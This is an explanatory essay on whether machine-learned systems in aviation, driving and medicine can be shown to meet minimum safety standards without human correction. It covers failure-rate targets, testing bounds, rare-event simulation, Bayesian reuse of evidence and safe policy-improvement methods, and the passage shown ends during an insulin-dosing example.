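# Can learned systems meet minimum performance standards in safety-critical tasks without human correction?

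## What a minimum performance standard demands, and what counts as human correction

A safety-critical task is one in which failure can kill people, injure them or cause other serious harm. Examples include flying an airliner, controlling a train's brakes and delivering radiation therapy. A minimum performance standard sets the level that a system must meet before anyone may use it for such a task, such as a maximum rate of dangerous failures or a minimum share of tumours found. For decades the software for these tasks followed rules that programmers had written. Some of it now consists of learned systems, whose behaviour comes from fitting a mathematical model to data or experience.

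A learned system acquires its rules through training, so reviewers cannot check them line by line as they could rules written by a programmer. Its behaviour may also change after people have come to rely on it, because developers retrain the model or it keeps learning in use. Evidence can only partly settle whether such a system can stay above the required level without human correction, since the answer also depends on how high that level is and what counts as correction.

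### Risk, and how much of it people accept

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025), which covers knowledge and practice up to the end of 2024, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Safety risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, so a reactor meltdown (very rare, very severe) and a car crash (common, usually less severe) can be compared on one scale. Tolerable risk is the level of risk that society accepts in a given context, and a system is safe when its risk is below that level.

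This scheme allows some risk of failure, but engineers cannot work out the tolerable level by themselves. The Wright brothers accepted risks that no airline passenger would accept now, and the tolerable risk for the same aircraft may differ between commercial and military service. The committee wants engineers, companies, regulators and the public to agree on the level, and warns that setting it too low holds back innovation while setting it too high reduces safety.

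Commercial aviation has the best-known numbers. Its overall objective is less than one accident per ten million flight hours from failures of the aircraft's systems. Dividing that objective among 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident leaves one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour for each, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. The 100 was an arbitrary assumption, according to a summary of European guidance by Sofema Aviation Services (2024), a training firm. Regulators needed a figure because otherwise nobody could judge one system until someone had analysed all of them together. The one-in-a-billion standard is therefore partly a convention, though one with a good record. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, which the National Academies committee translates into one person flying daily for about 25,000 years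 before a fatal accident.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which describes ways for manufacturers to comply with the agency's rules, allows less severe failures to be more probable. Other industries express a similar idea through safety integrity levels, which run from SIL 1 for the least critical functions to SIL 4 for the most critical. The committee's examples are traffic lights at a junction, which might need only SIL 1, and the electronic controls of a fly-by-wire aircraft, which need SIL 4. A higher level usually means more duplicated parts, more rigorous tests and tighter limits on design and operation. The level depends on the consequences of a failure, so replacing hand-written code with a neural network does not lower it.

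Because risk includes severity, a system that fails less often is not always safer. *Safety*, a chapter of the Carnegie Mellon textbook *Machine Learning in Production*, repeats an example from safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a pressure tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, it may do so at a higher pressure and cause more damage. A thinner, less reliable tank with a relief valve can be safer.

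A minimum performance standard requires a definition of failure. That is harder to give for chatbots, or for software that recommends treatments to clinicians. The workshop report *Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes safety in those settings as less well defined and dependent on context. Whether a system meets a minimum standard has a clear answer only where people have agreed on the standard.

### From an aircraft to a neural network

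Before a machine learning team can train a network to meet a limit on failures per flight hour, someone has to translate that limit into a property of the network that the team can measure. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) presents a complete worked example.

The example is an aircraft emergency braking system. A forward-facing camera films the airport surface while the aircraft taxis. A deep neural network searches each image for No Entry signs, and a simple piece of conventional software decides from the network's outputs whether a sign is really there. If so, the crew gets a warning. (The system can also brake on its own, but Pai leaves that function out of the analysis.)

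The derivation starts from the consequences of failure. Pilots already watch for the signs, so a missing warning removes only a backup. Pai follows an earlier safety assessment in rating the failure as minor. Aviation guidance allows minor failures a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour, which becomes the quantitative safety objective. Analysts then draw a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures can combine to cause the bad outcome, and divide the allowance among the components. The sign detector's share is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, where an average flight lasts four hours and passes two signs. Pai halves this figure because there are two signs, so the detector may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

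The system must also detect signs quickly. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (about 15 metres per second), the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, the brakes can slow the aircraft by 6 metres per second every second, and the system must detect signs from at most 85 metres away. Reaction and braking therefore use up about 66 of those metres, which leaves little more than a second for detection. At its working rate, the network processes twelve images in that time.

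The conventional software confirms a sign if the network has found it in at least six of the twelve. The warning therefore fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the chance of a miss in any one image, and misses are independent of one another, then

P(no warning) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7, 8, …, 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways of choosing i images out of twelve. The result equals 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little tighter, at 0.1. The network must find the sign in at least 90 per cent of the images that contain one, and a developer can check that on test data (Pai's worst-case estimate is 26,393 independent samples).

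Ninety per cent is lenient for an aircraft, partly because the pilot remains the main barrier against entering the wrong taxiway. Without the pilot's lookout, the same failure would be more serious, so the allowance would shrink. Even if it shrank a millionfold, as it would if the failure moved from the minor class to the catastrophic one, the network could still miss the sign in about 1.6 per cent of images under the formula.

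That result is unrealistically good because it assumes that misses in different frames are independent. Successive frames of one video resemble each other, so glare that hides a sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, the network detects a given sign in all twelve images or in none. A 10 per cent miss rate per image then means that the network fails to report one sign in ten, which is 500 times the allowance.

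Pai concedes that the images are not independent, but says he assumes independence only to set the requirements, and that testers must verify each one, including the overall limit of 2 in 10,000, on realistic image sequences. That is reasonable, but it means the 90 per cent figure cannot stand alone as evidence of safety. The evidence must come mainly from the test on whole sequences. Pai also assumes a working camera, uncorrupted data and nothing in the scene that resembles a No Entry sign. He leaves false alarms and misclassifications in single images for later work, and admits that without them the requirements are more optimistic than they should be.

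Assigning such a network a failure probability is odd. Aviation authorities do not ask for one from ordinary software. They ask for rigorous development, with the degree of rigour set by the severity of a failure. A trained network with fixed parameters also always gives the same output for the same input. Pai's definition therefore takes the chance from the operating conditions, and the failure probability is the total probability of receiving an input on which the network is wrong. This probability depends on both the network and its operating conditions, so it can change when the conditions change even if the network does not.

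### Averages and worst cases

Machine learning researchers have mostly reported averages. In Frueh (2025), *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, a member of the National Academies committee, contrasts this with safety engineers, who worry about the worst case, especially when a machine could hit a person. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, who chaired the committee, says people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97 per cent, whereas safety engineers would like an error rate of 10⁻⁹.

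The National Academies committee's 97 per cent is not directly comparable with aviation's one in a billion. The committee's figure comes from a 2019 paper and is the share of photographs that a model classified correctly on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, while aviation's is a rate per flight hour. An hour of driving or flying contains many images, and many errors on single images do no harm. Connecting the two numbers requires a design with a stated rule for what happens after an error, as in the braking example. But the committee's practical conclusion does not depend on the exact figures. The committee holds that existing machine learning methods alone cannot close the gap, and that engineers must close it with other sensors, fault detection and safeguards around the learned component, so that the whole system can meet a standard that its network alone does not.

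A bigger problem with averages is that they can conceal poor performance on rare cases. Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error, and often the easiest way to do that is to get common cases right at the expense of rare ones. Suppose that 99 per cent of a detector's images come from daytime and 1 per cent from night. An update cuts the daytime error from 2 per cent to 1 per cent and raises the night-time error from 5 per cent to 20 per cent. The average error falls from about 2.0 per cent to 1.2 per cent, so the update is a clear success by the usual measure, even though the night-time error has quadrupled.

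Average performance also fails to carry over from one place to another when there is distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. The National Academies committee mentions medical imaging systems trained on patients of a university hospital and then used on a very different population, such as military veterans or people in rural areas. Cases that were rare in training become common, and the error rate goes up. In another example, a racing drone whose controller had learned by trial and error beat the Swiss drone racing champion by half a second, but the committee notes that human champions easily outflew it after a small change to the track.

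Safety engineers deal with this by restricting the conditions in which a system may operate. In driving, the permitted combination of conditions, such as roads, weather and light, is called the operational design domain. A demand that performance stay above the floor "in all operating conditions" means in every condition within that domain. Pappas sees a conflict between this approach and machine learning researchers' aim of building models that work in all environments. Restriction also requires detecting when the car has left the domain, for example by driving into fog. If a learned component does this from camera images, it will make mistakes of its own.

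The committee concluded that the components of its day give too little weight to rare events and "cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions". It proposed dividing the domain into scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, then gathering data and setting an accuracy target for each one separately. The targets would be stricter where a mistake would do more harm.

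### Frozen systems and changing ones

The braking network is a frozen system, meaning that its parameters do not change while it is in use. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* makes a similar distinction between "learned AI", which stays under the designer's direct control, and "learning AI", which adapts in its operating environment. In a passage quoted by Urban Air Mobility News, the agency writes that designers can assure the safety of a learned system as part of design and validation. Learning AI is harder to assure because it may adapt in ways that degrade its performance and weaken its initial safety profile.

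Continual learning means changing a system's parameters repeatedly after deployment. This can happen away from the vehicle. For example, a manufacturer may collect data from its vehicles, retrain the model at headquarters and send out a new version every few weeks. Each vehicle's parameters stay fixed between updates, but the fleet as a whole keeps learning. In self-improvement, the system itself proposes changes meant to raise its performance, and it may install them. Both processes need an update gate, which is the test, mathematical proof or human reviewer that determines whether a proposed change goes in.

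A frozen system becomes outdated in what the committee calls open worlds, such as roads and hospitals, where new kinds of vehicle or disease appear even inside the permitted domain. The committee therefore treats as a requirement an "outer loop" of detecting novelty, collecting data on it, retraining, and verifying again. But these updates also make earlier test results out of date, because those results describe only the version tested.

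### Three kinds of correction

People can correct a machine at quite different moments, and a system may do without one kind of correction while depending heavily on another.

The most visible kind of human correction is taking over in the moment. The levels of driving automation published by the engineering body SAE International are largely a ranking of how much a system relies on it. At Level 2 the driver must stay engaged and ready to take control at any time. At Level 3 the driver may disengage but must respond when the car requests it. At Level 4 the car needs no human intervention inside its domain, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere. The pilot in the braking example provides this kind of correction, and the whole calculation depends on it.

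Approving updates is slower and happens out of sight. An engineer or regulator reviews a new version and approves or rejects it. Dietterich describes the outer loop as a mixture of automated processes and "human organizational processes" that retrain and revalidate the system, so in his account people remain part of the loop even when no one is operating the system.

After a failure, a company may also withdraw a version, fix the fault, or forbid operation in the conditions that caused the failure. The committee lists monitoring and maintenance among the ordinary steps of a functional safety assessment, and Jonathan How of MIT, a committee member, stresses reporting near misses as well as accidents. The committee notes that carmakers already switch off automated features in higher-risk situations, though such restrictions can also come before any failure.

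Having nobody at the wheel of a Level 4 taxi therefore removes only one kind of human correction. If the maker's staff approve each release and ground the fleet after a bad crash, the taxi's record is evidence about the car and those people together. But an automatic run-time safeguard, such as a simple program that overrides a learned controller when an obstacle is too close, is part of the machine, so a system that relies on one may still be working without human correction.

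### One question or three

Asking whether a learned system can meet a minimum standard without human correction raises three questions. Does its performance improve as it learns? Does it stay above the minimum in every operating condition? Can anyone show before deployment that it will?

The answer to one of these questions can be yes while the answer to the next is no. The detector that got better by day and worse by night had improved on average, but may well have fallen below the minimum standard after dark. A frozen system might meet its standard for years without improving. A system might also meet its standard without anyone being able to know it. Engineers usually present their grounds for confidence as a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a learned system, part of that argument assumes that the training data vary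 in all the ways that matter, so that the system will detect when a situation is new. The National Academies committee finds that nobody can check this assumption before deployment.

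## How much testing shows that a failure rate is low enough

Even if nobody can check whether the training data cover everything that matters, an assessor can run the finished system and count its failures. This requires no knowledge of how the system works internally, so it suits neural networks as well as hand-written code. However, the system has to run for a long time to show that its failure rate is low enough.

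### The bound when nothing fails

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of r per hour, and each hour is independent of the others. Its chance of getting through one hour without a failure is 1 − r, so its chance of getting through t hours is (1 − r)ᵗ, which is very close to e^(−rt) when r is small.

Now suppose the system has run for t hours without failing, and a regulator wants to know whether its rate is below r. If the true rate were r or higher, a clean run of that length would have had a probability of at most e^(−rt). The regulator chooses a small probability, a, of passing a system that bad, and demands a run long enough that

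e^(−rt) ≤ a, which means t ≥ ln(1/a) / r

For 95 per cent confidence, a is 0.05 and ln(1/a) is 2.996, so the system needs to run for about 3/r hours (or miles, flights or patients) without a failure. A system whose true failure rate is exactly r would still pass this test one time in twenty. Passing does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the system is safe.

Whether testing alone can show that a system meets a standard depends mostly on how strict the standard is. Aviation's standard of one failure in a billion hours requires at least 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take about 342,000 years for one machine running day and night, or 342 years for a thousand machines. A standard of one failure in 10,000 uses requires at least 30,000 uses without a failure, which a laboratory might well manage.

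### Aircraft software

In 1993, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a flight system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they report that testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. The cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies. Butler and Finelli assume that every input has the same chance of causing a failure, and note that testing would take even longer if the chance varied during the mission.

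A program's failure rate usually falls as developers find and fix faults, but testing until it is low enough can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to the falling failure rates from an earlier experiment to estimate when the programs would be good enough. In one program, the chance of failure per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend held, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it. For five other programs, the estimates were between 45,000 and 680,000 years. This matters for learned systems because a falling failure rate is often the evidence their developers have.

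Engineers can also have separate teams write three programs and use the majority result. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours, independently of the others, two will fail together about three times in 10 billion hours, and engineers can calculate this without testing the combination for that long. But if joint failures actually happen once in 10 million hours, testers could run the system for 100 years, probably see none, and think it over 300 times safer than it is. An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson found far more joint failures among 27 versions of one program than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Pai's braking example has the same weakness, because it assumes that misses in successive images are independent.

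Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, came to much the same conclusion by Bayesian inference, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate (the prior) and revises it as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts with no knowledge at all, a system that has run t₀ hours without failing has a chance of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

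of running another t hours without failing. After 1,000 clean hours it has an even chance of lasting 1,000 more. For an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it needs a billion clean hours behind it. A stronger prior shortens the test, but it must be nearly as strong as the conclusion. In one of their examples, an observer wants a median time to failure of a million hours and will test for only a thousand. That observer essentially has to believe in the million hours from the start.

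Littlewood and Strigini (2011) explain in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on what evidence people can feasibly collect. They did not claim that testing stops being useful at a fixed number, though later writers often attributed one to them. They also did not think the aviation standard unreasonable. Even at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

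### Road deaths

Driving has a much easier target. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on US roads, or about one death in 3.7 million hours at an average of 25 miles per hour. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million failure-free miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, that 100 cars driving day and night at that speed would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

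That would show only that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers are on average. Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles of driving it would take to show that the cars are 20 per cent safer, with 95 per cent confidence and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20 per cent lower |
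|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

For deaths, the 100 cars would need about 500 years. If the cars were only 5 per cent safer than human drivers, they would need to drive 215 billion miles. Even these estimates are optimistic, because Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

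The comparable calculation for measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent gives 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving. Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, called this "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year would cover that distance in 14 years. Strigini replied in the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation at all. A fleet of 100,000 cars can produce the evidence only after someone has allowed it to operate without that evidence. He adds that the calculation assumes the car and the way people use it never change. He still finds this best case useful, since a claim that fails even under that assumption is certainly too strong.

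### When failures happen

A death during the test means that more miles are needed to show that a car meets the standard, but it doesn't prove that the car misses it. In general, a test with k failures is long enough if the chance of seeing k or fewer, at a true rate of r, is at most a. At 95 per cent confidence, the required distance rises from 3/r with no failures to 4.7/r with one and 6.3/r with two. A fleet with one death therefore needs 435 million miles to support the same claim that a fleet with no deaths could support with 275 million.

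The tester also has to fix the plan in advance. Suppose a company plans to test for 275 million miles without a death but, after a death occurs, extends the test to 435 million miles. A car whose death rate is exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, and passes about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

In practice the company will also repair the fault, so the repaired car will differ from the one it tested. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system. They see no way to become confident in a repair except by running the repaired system for a long time without a failure. They also cite evidence that in some large systems with a long history of repairs, the next repair is as likely to do harm as good.

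### Miles that resemble future use

All these formulas assume that the test draws its situations from the same mix the system will meet in use, which engineers call the operational profile. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) treat a network's failure probability as dependent on this profile, and so does Pai.

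Even when test miles have the right overall mixture of conditions, they may be too few to show that a system meets a standard in every condition. Suppose a fleet has driven 275 million miles without a death, but only 1 per cent of them in heavy rain at night. That leaves 2.75 million miles in that condition, and the upper bound on its death rate is 109 per 100 million miles, a hundred times higher than the overall bound. To get the same assurance for rainy nights as for driving overall, a company would need 275 million miles without a death on rainy nights. Kalra and Paddock's figures, already large, apply only to the average rate across conditions, which is easier to establish.

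### New software every six weeks

A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and receives new software every six weeks would drive 24 million miles on each version. Even if nobody died, the upper bound on the death rate would be 3 divided by 24 million, or 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles, which is more than eleven times the human rate. To bring the bound down to the human rate, the company would have to keep one version unchanged for 69 weeks or run a fleet more than eleven times as large.

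If the company combines the miles from all its versions, it can bound only their average death rate, and passengers ride in the newest version. After two years it has 416 million miles across about seventeen versions, and with no deaths the bound on the average is 0.72 deaths per 100 million miles, well below the human rate. Yet a version that would kill five people per 100 million miles, more than four times the human rate, still has a 30 per cent chance of completing its six weeks without a death.

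A record of successful updates gives only limited assurance about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. An observer with no other information should give the next attempt a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Even if all seventeen versions were known to have met the standard, the eighteenth would have an 18/19 probability of meeting it. One release in nineteen might then fall short, and the method does not identify which.

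Koopman (2025), also in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that weekly updates and constant changes in the surroundings may each invalidate earlier experience. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is stricter and requires test evidence to come from the same version of the software. It allows developers to use a trend across versions as support, but requires some road testing of each one. For machine-learned components, it says that reusing older data is probably infeasible because nobody can explain the models well enough to show what has stayed the same. That seems right for a network retrained from end to end, but too strict for an update that only corrects a map.

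### Counting lesser events

Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so their rates can be measured sooner. The 24 million miles driven by a single version are several times the distances in the table's failure-free column for injuries and crashes. But real fleets have crashes, so the last column is more realistic, and 24 million miles is less than every distance in it. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, 24 million miles would be enough to show that a version has fewer crashes than human drivers only if it had roughly 30 per cent fewer, and fewer injuries only if it had about 43 per cent fewer.

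Drawing conclusions about deaths from such figures requires assuming that fatal and minor crashes are related in the new system as they are with human drivers, which may be wrong. A car that brakes early and never speeds could have very few minor collisions and still, once in many million miles, drive at full speed into something it has failed to recognise. The human baseline is also less certain for minor crashes, because people do not report them all. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles but estimate the true figure at 382, so a company could make its system look twice as safe by using the higher figure as the baseline.

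### Simulation and rare-event sampling

Computers can drive a billion simulated miles without endangering anyone. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. But the simulator may not reproduce the world accurately, and the program that judges each run may miss a failure. More simulated miles do not reduce either doubt. If an assessor thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the simulator leaves out something deadly, that 1 per cent remains after a trillion miles.

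Some published tests don't show whether a system's failure rate is low enough. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that the rates hold on real roads. It also describes a test set with only 4 distinct scenarios and another 48 that varied only objects that didn't affect how the car drove.

Plain simulation also wastes most of its runs on uneventful driving. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reviews ways to reduce test effort, including importance sampling, which simulates dangerous situations far more often than they occur and then corrects for the excess. Suppose a pedestrian steps out of the dark on one trip in a million. The tester makes it happen on one simulated trip in ten, which is 100,000 times as often, so each resulting collision counts as 1/100,000 of a collision. If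 the car hits the pedestrian 50 times in 10,000 simulated trips, the estimated rate is 50 × 10⁻⁵ / 10⁴, or 5 collisions in 100 million trips. Plain simulation would need an average of 20 million trips to produce one such collision.

Subset simulation splits a rare event into a chain of less rare ones, such as coming within ten metres of an obstacle, then within two, then hitting it. It estimates the probability of the rare event by multiplying the probabilities of each step given the one before, so six steps with a probability of one in ten each give one in a million.

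*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two of these methods found rare failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where plain random testing found none. Finding failures is easier than measuring how often they occur. To estimate a rate, the tester must know how common each dangerous situation is (the one in a million above) and must sample every kind of situation in which the system fails. If the car also fails for a reason that nobody thought to simulate more often, the estimate will be too low, and the error won't be visible in the data. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) offers a guarantee that holds for a finite number of samples, but it covers sampling error and not errors in the simulator.

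*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) presents an adaptive method that was accurate on numerical examples for probabilities from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁵, which are still some way above the figures used in aviation. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of industrial testing, practitioners who discussed subset simulation already used similar techniques. They named the enormous number of ways traffic scenes can vary as a key limitation.

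Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹ for certain rare outputs of AI models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. They altered a model's parameters so that the outputs became common, then corrected for the change. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they had also estimated independently. But the randomness in these events comes from the model's own choices, and the model itself supplies the probability of each one. No comparable source exists for the probability of a road hazard such as a mattress falling off a lorry.

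### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Developers always know something about a system before they test it, and a Bayesian assessor can take that knowledge into account. But an optimistic prior can lead to an optimistic estimate of the failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference guards against this by having the assessor state only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, then using the least favourable prior consistent with them. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applies this method to driving.

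Take an assessor who is 90 per cent confident, before any driving, that a new version's death rate is at most a tenth of the human one, and who claims nothing about the remaining 10 per cent. The least favourable prior puts the 90 per cent at exactly a tenth of the human rate and the rest just above the human rate, where a clean record does least to rule it out. After t failure-free miles, with h for the human rate, the confidence that the version is no deadlier than people is

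0.9·e^(−0.1ht) / (0.9·e^(−0.1ht) + 0.1·e^(−ht))

An assessor who starts 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is low enough becomes about 92 per cent confident after the 24 million miles driven by one version. Reaching 95 per cent takes 76 million miles, compared with 275 million without a Bayesian method. An assessor who starts at 50 per cent needs 300 million. Nearly all of the saving comes from the assessor's prior confidence, and Strigini says much the same of his own group's work on cars.

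Some of that belief might come from the earlier version's record. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to the unknown failure rates before and after a change, so that an assessor can state how the two are likely to be related. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) counts a weighted part of the old evidence when a vehicle moves to a new environment, whereas the usual choice is to keep all of it or discard it.

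Doubt about the update still lowers confidence in the new version. If an assessor is 95 per cent confident that the old version met some failure rate and 95 per cent confident that the update made it no worse, together these guarantee only 90 per cent confidence that the new version meets that rate. The old version's driving record can hardly justify a belief as strong as the one in the example, since showing a tenth of the human death rate at 95 per cent confidence takes 2.75 billion miles without a death.

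Assessors of conventional software sometimes argue that a simple, carefully verified program may contain no faults, which gives them a very strong prior. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that anyone can argue this for a machine learning model built for a real-world task, because failures in such models are too easy to find.

A company can also build confidence in stages, each covering only a limited stretch of future driving. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes this as "confidence bootstrapping", in which a fleet starts small and grows as clean driving accumulates. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a version with 24 million clean miles has a 96 per cent chance of driving one million more without a death. However, passengers and pedestrians are exposed to risk while the company gathers this evidence, and after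 each update it must decide how much of the evidence still applies. The same source describes methods that carry evidence across changes to a vehicle by assuming that the changes were improvements. Miles driven by the old version cannot support that assumption, so it needs evidence about the update itself.

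## Statistical guarantees that an update is an improvement

The most direct evidence about an update comes from testing the new version against the old one. If the new version fails less often, it is an improvement, but it may still not meet the minimum standard.

An update can lower the average failure rate while raising it in a rare condition, as with the detector that got better by day and worse by night. Suppose the standard allows a system to fail in at most 5 per cent of cases in each condition. An update cuts the failure rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent in common conditions (99 per cent of use) but raises it from 2 per cent to 10 per cent in a rare one (1 per cent of use). The average falls from 1.01 per cent to about 0.6 per cent, but the system no longer meets the standard in the rare condition.

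In a test on 10,000 randomly chosen cases, the old version would fail about 101 times and the new one about 60, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Only about 100 of those cases would come from the rare condition, and the eight extra failures there would be outweighed by the improvement on the other cases. An update gate that tests the average failure rate would install this update, because the new version does fail less often on average.

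A system can also improve in every condition and still fail to meet a minimum standard. For example, its failure rate might drop from 20 per cent to 12 per cent in each condition when the limit is 5 per cent.

### The policy improvement theorem

The classic guarantee of improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A policy is the system's rule for choosing an action in each situation, or state. Let V(s) be the total reward that the old policy can expect from state s onwards, with later rewards counting a little less than earlier ones. Let Q(s, a) be the total it can expect if it takes action a once and then goes back to its old rule. The policy improvement theorem states that

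if Q(s, π′(s)) ≥ V(s) in every state s, then V′(s) ≥ V(s) in every state s

where π′(s) is the action the new policy chooses and V′ is the new policy's expected reward.

The proof switches from the old policy to the new one a step at a time. By assumption, using the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards is no worse than using the old one throughout. The same holds in whatever state comes next, so using the new policy for two steps is no worse either. Repeating the argument shows that using the new policy throughout is no worse than using the old one.

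This guarantee is stronger than one about averages because it covers every state. If the reward counted only failures and the system could tell when it was in the rare condition, the update in the example would not satisfy the theorem's premise. But the theorem assumes that the values of Q are exact, that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, and that the environment does not change. The guarantee also applies to total reward, which may include more than safety. If a taxi's reward depends on both journey time and collisions, a new policy can earn a higher reward by saving time even if it causes more collisions.

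Developers estimate Q from data, and the estimates are worst for the states that appear least often in the data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) therefore restricts how far a new policy may depart from the old one where data are scarce. It proves a bound on performance that holds in every state with high probability, but one version of the proof needs a strong condition on the new policy that leads to cautious solutions. Another version drops that condition and assumes instead that uncertainty about the next step is limited by uncertainty about the current one. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) shows that this assumption does not hold in general. It might fail, for example, when a state that is common in the data can lead to many states that are rare in it.

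### High-confidence policy improvement

In 2015, Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh published a method that tests the finished policy instead of relying on estimates for every state. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020), the user chooses a lower bound on performance and a small probability δ. The algorithm counts as safe if its chance of proposing a policy below the bound is at most δ.

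The method tests a new policy without running it, by using importance sampling to reweight records of the old one. Suppose the old policy brakes early at a certain junction on 20 per cent of trips, chosen at random, and the new policy would do so on 80 per cent. Each recorded trip with early braking then counts four times, and each trip without it counts a quarter. From the weighted records, the algorithm calculates a lower confidence limit on the new policy's average performance, and it proposes the policy only if that limit is above the minimum the user has set.

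The weights multiply over a series of decisions, so a trip with ten decisions like this one could count about a million times. A few trips may therefore dominate the estimate and push the lower confidence limit far below it. The old policy must also have tried the actions that the new one prefers, or the records will contain no data on them. Approximate confidence limits need less data, but the guarantee is then also approximate, and policies that pass such tests are only "semi-safe".

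*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies the idea to a driving policy that keeps learning. A candidate replaces the current policy when the lower confidence limit on its performance is above the current policy's estimated performance. Performance is therefore expected to rise with each replacement. However, the rule accounts for uncertainty in the candidate's estimate but not in the current policy's. If the test data happen to understate the current policy's performance, a worse candidate may pass more often than the stated confidence suggests.

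### Seldonian algorithms

The 2015 method guards against only one kind of bad outcome, a policy whose average reward is too low. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended it to harms that users define for themselves. They call the resulting algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, which is above zero when the behaviour is unacceptable, and a probability δ. The designer must then build a learning algorithm a that, given random data D, satisfies

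Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The basic version divides its data into two parts. In candidate selection, it uses one part to find a solution that should perform well and is likely to pass the safety test. In the safety test, it uses the other part to calculate a confidence limit on g for that candidate. The test uses separate data because a candidate chosen for looking safe on some data will tend to look safer on those data than it really is. The algorithm returns the candidate if the limit is low enough, and "no solution found" otherwise.

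An output of "no solution found" may mean that there are too few data for the confidence the user wants, or that no solution could satisfy the user's demands. UMass' *AI Safety*, the researchers' introduction to the method, explains that the guarantee has to be probabilistic because an algorithm that needed certainty could never act. When an existing system is already in use, "no solution found" leaves it unchanged.

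Thomas and colleagues tried the approach on insulin doses for type 1 diabetes, using a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted as a substitute for animal trials. Before a meal, a dose calculator recommends

dose = (blood glucose − target) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR

where CF and CR are settings that need adjusting to the patient. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma or death. Too little leaves blood sugar high, which does its damage over a longer time.

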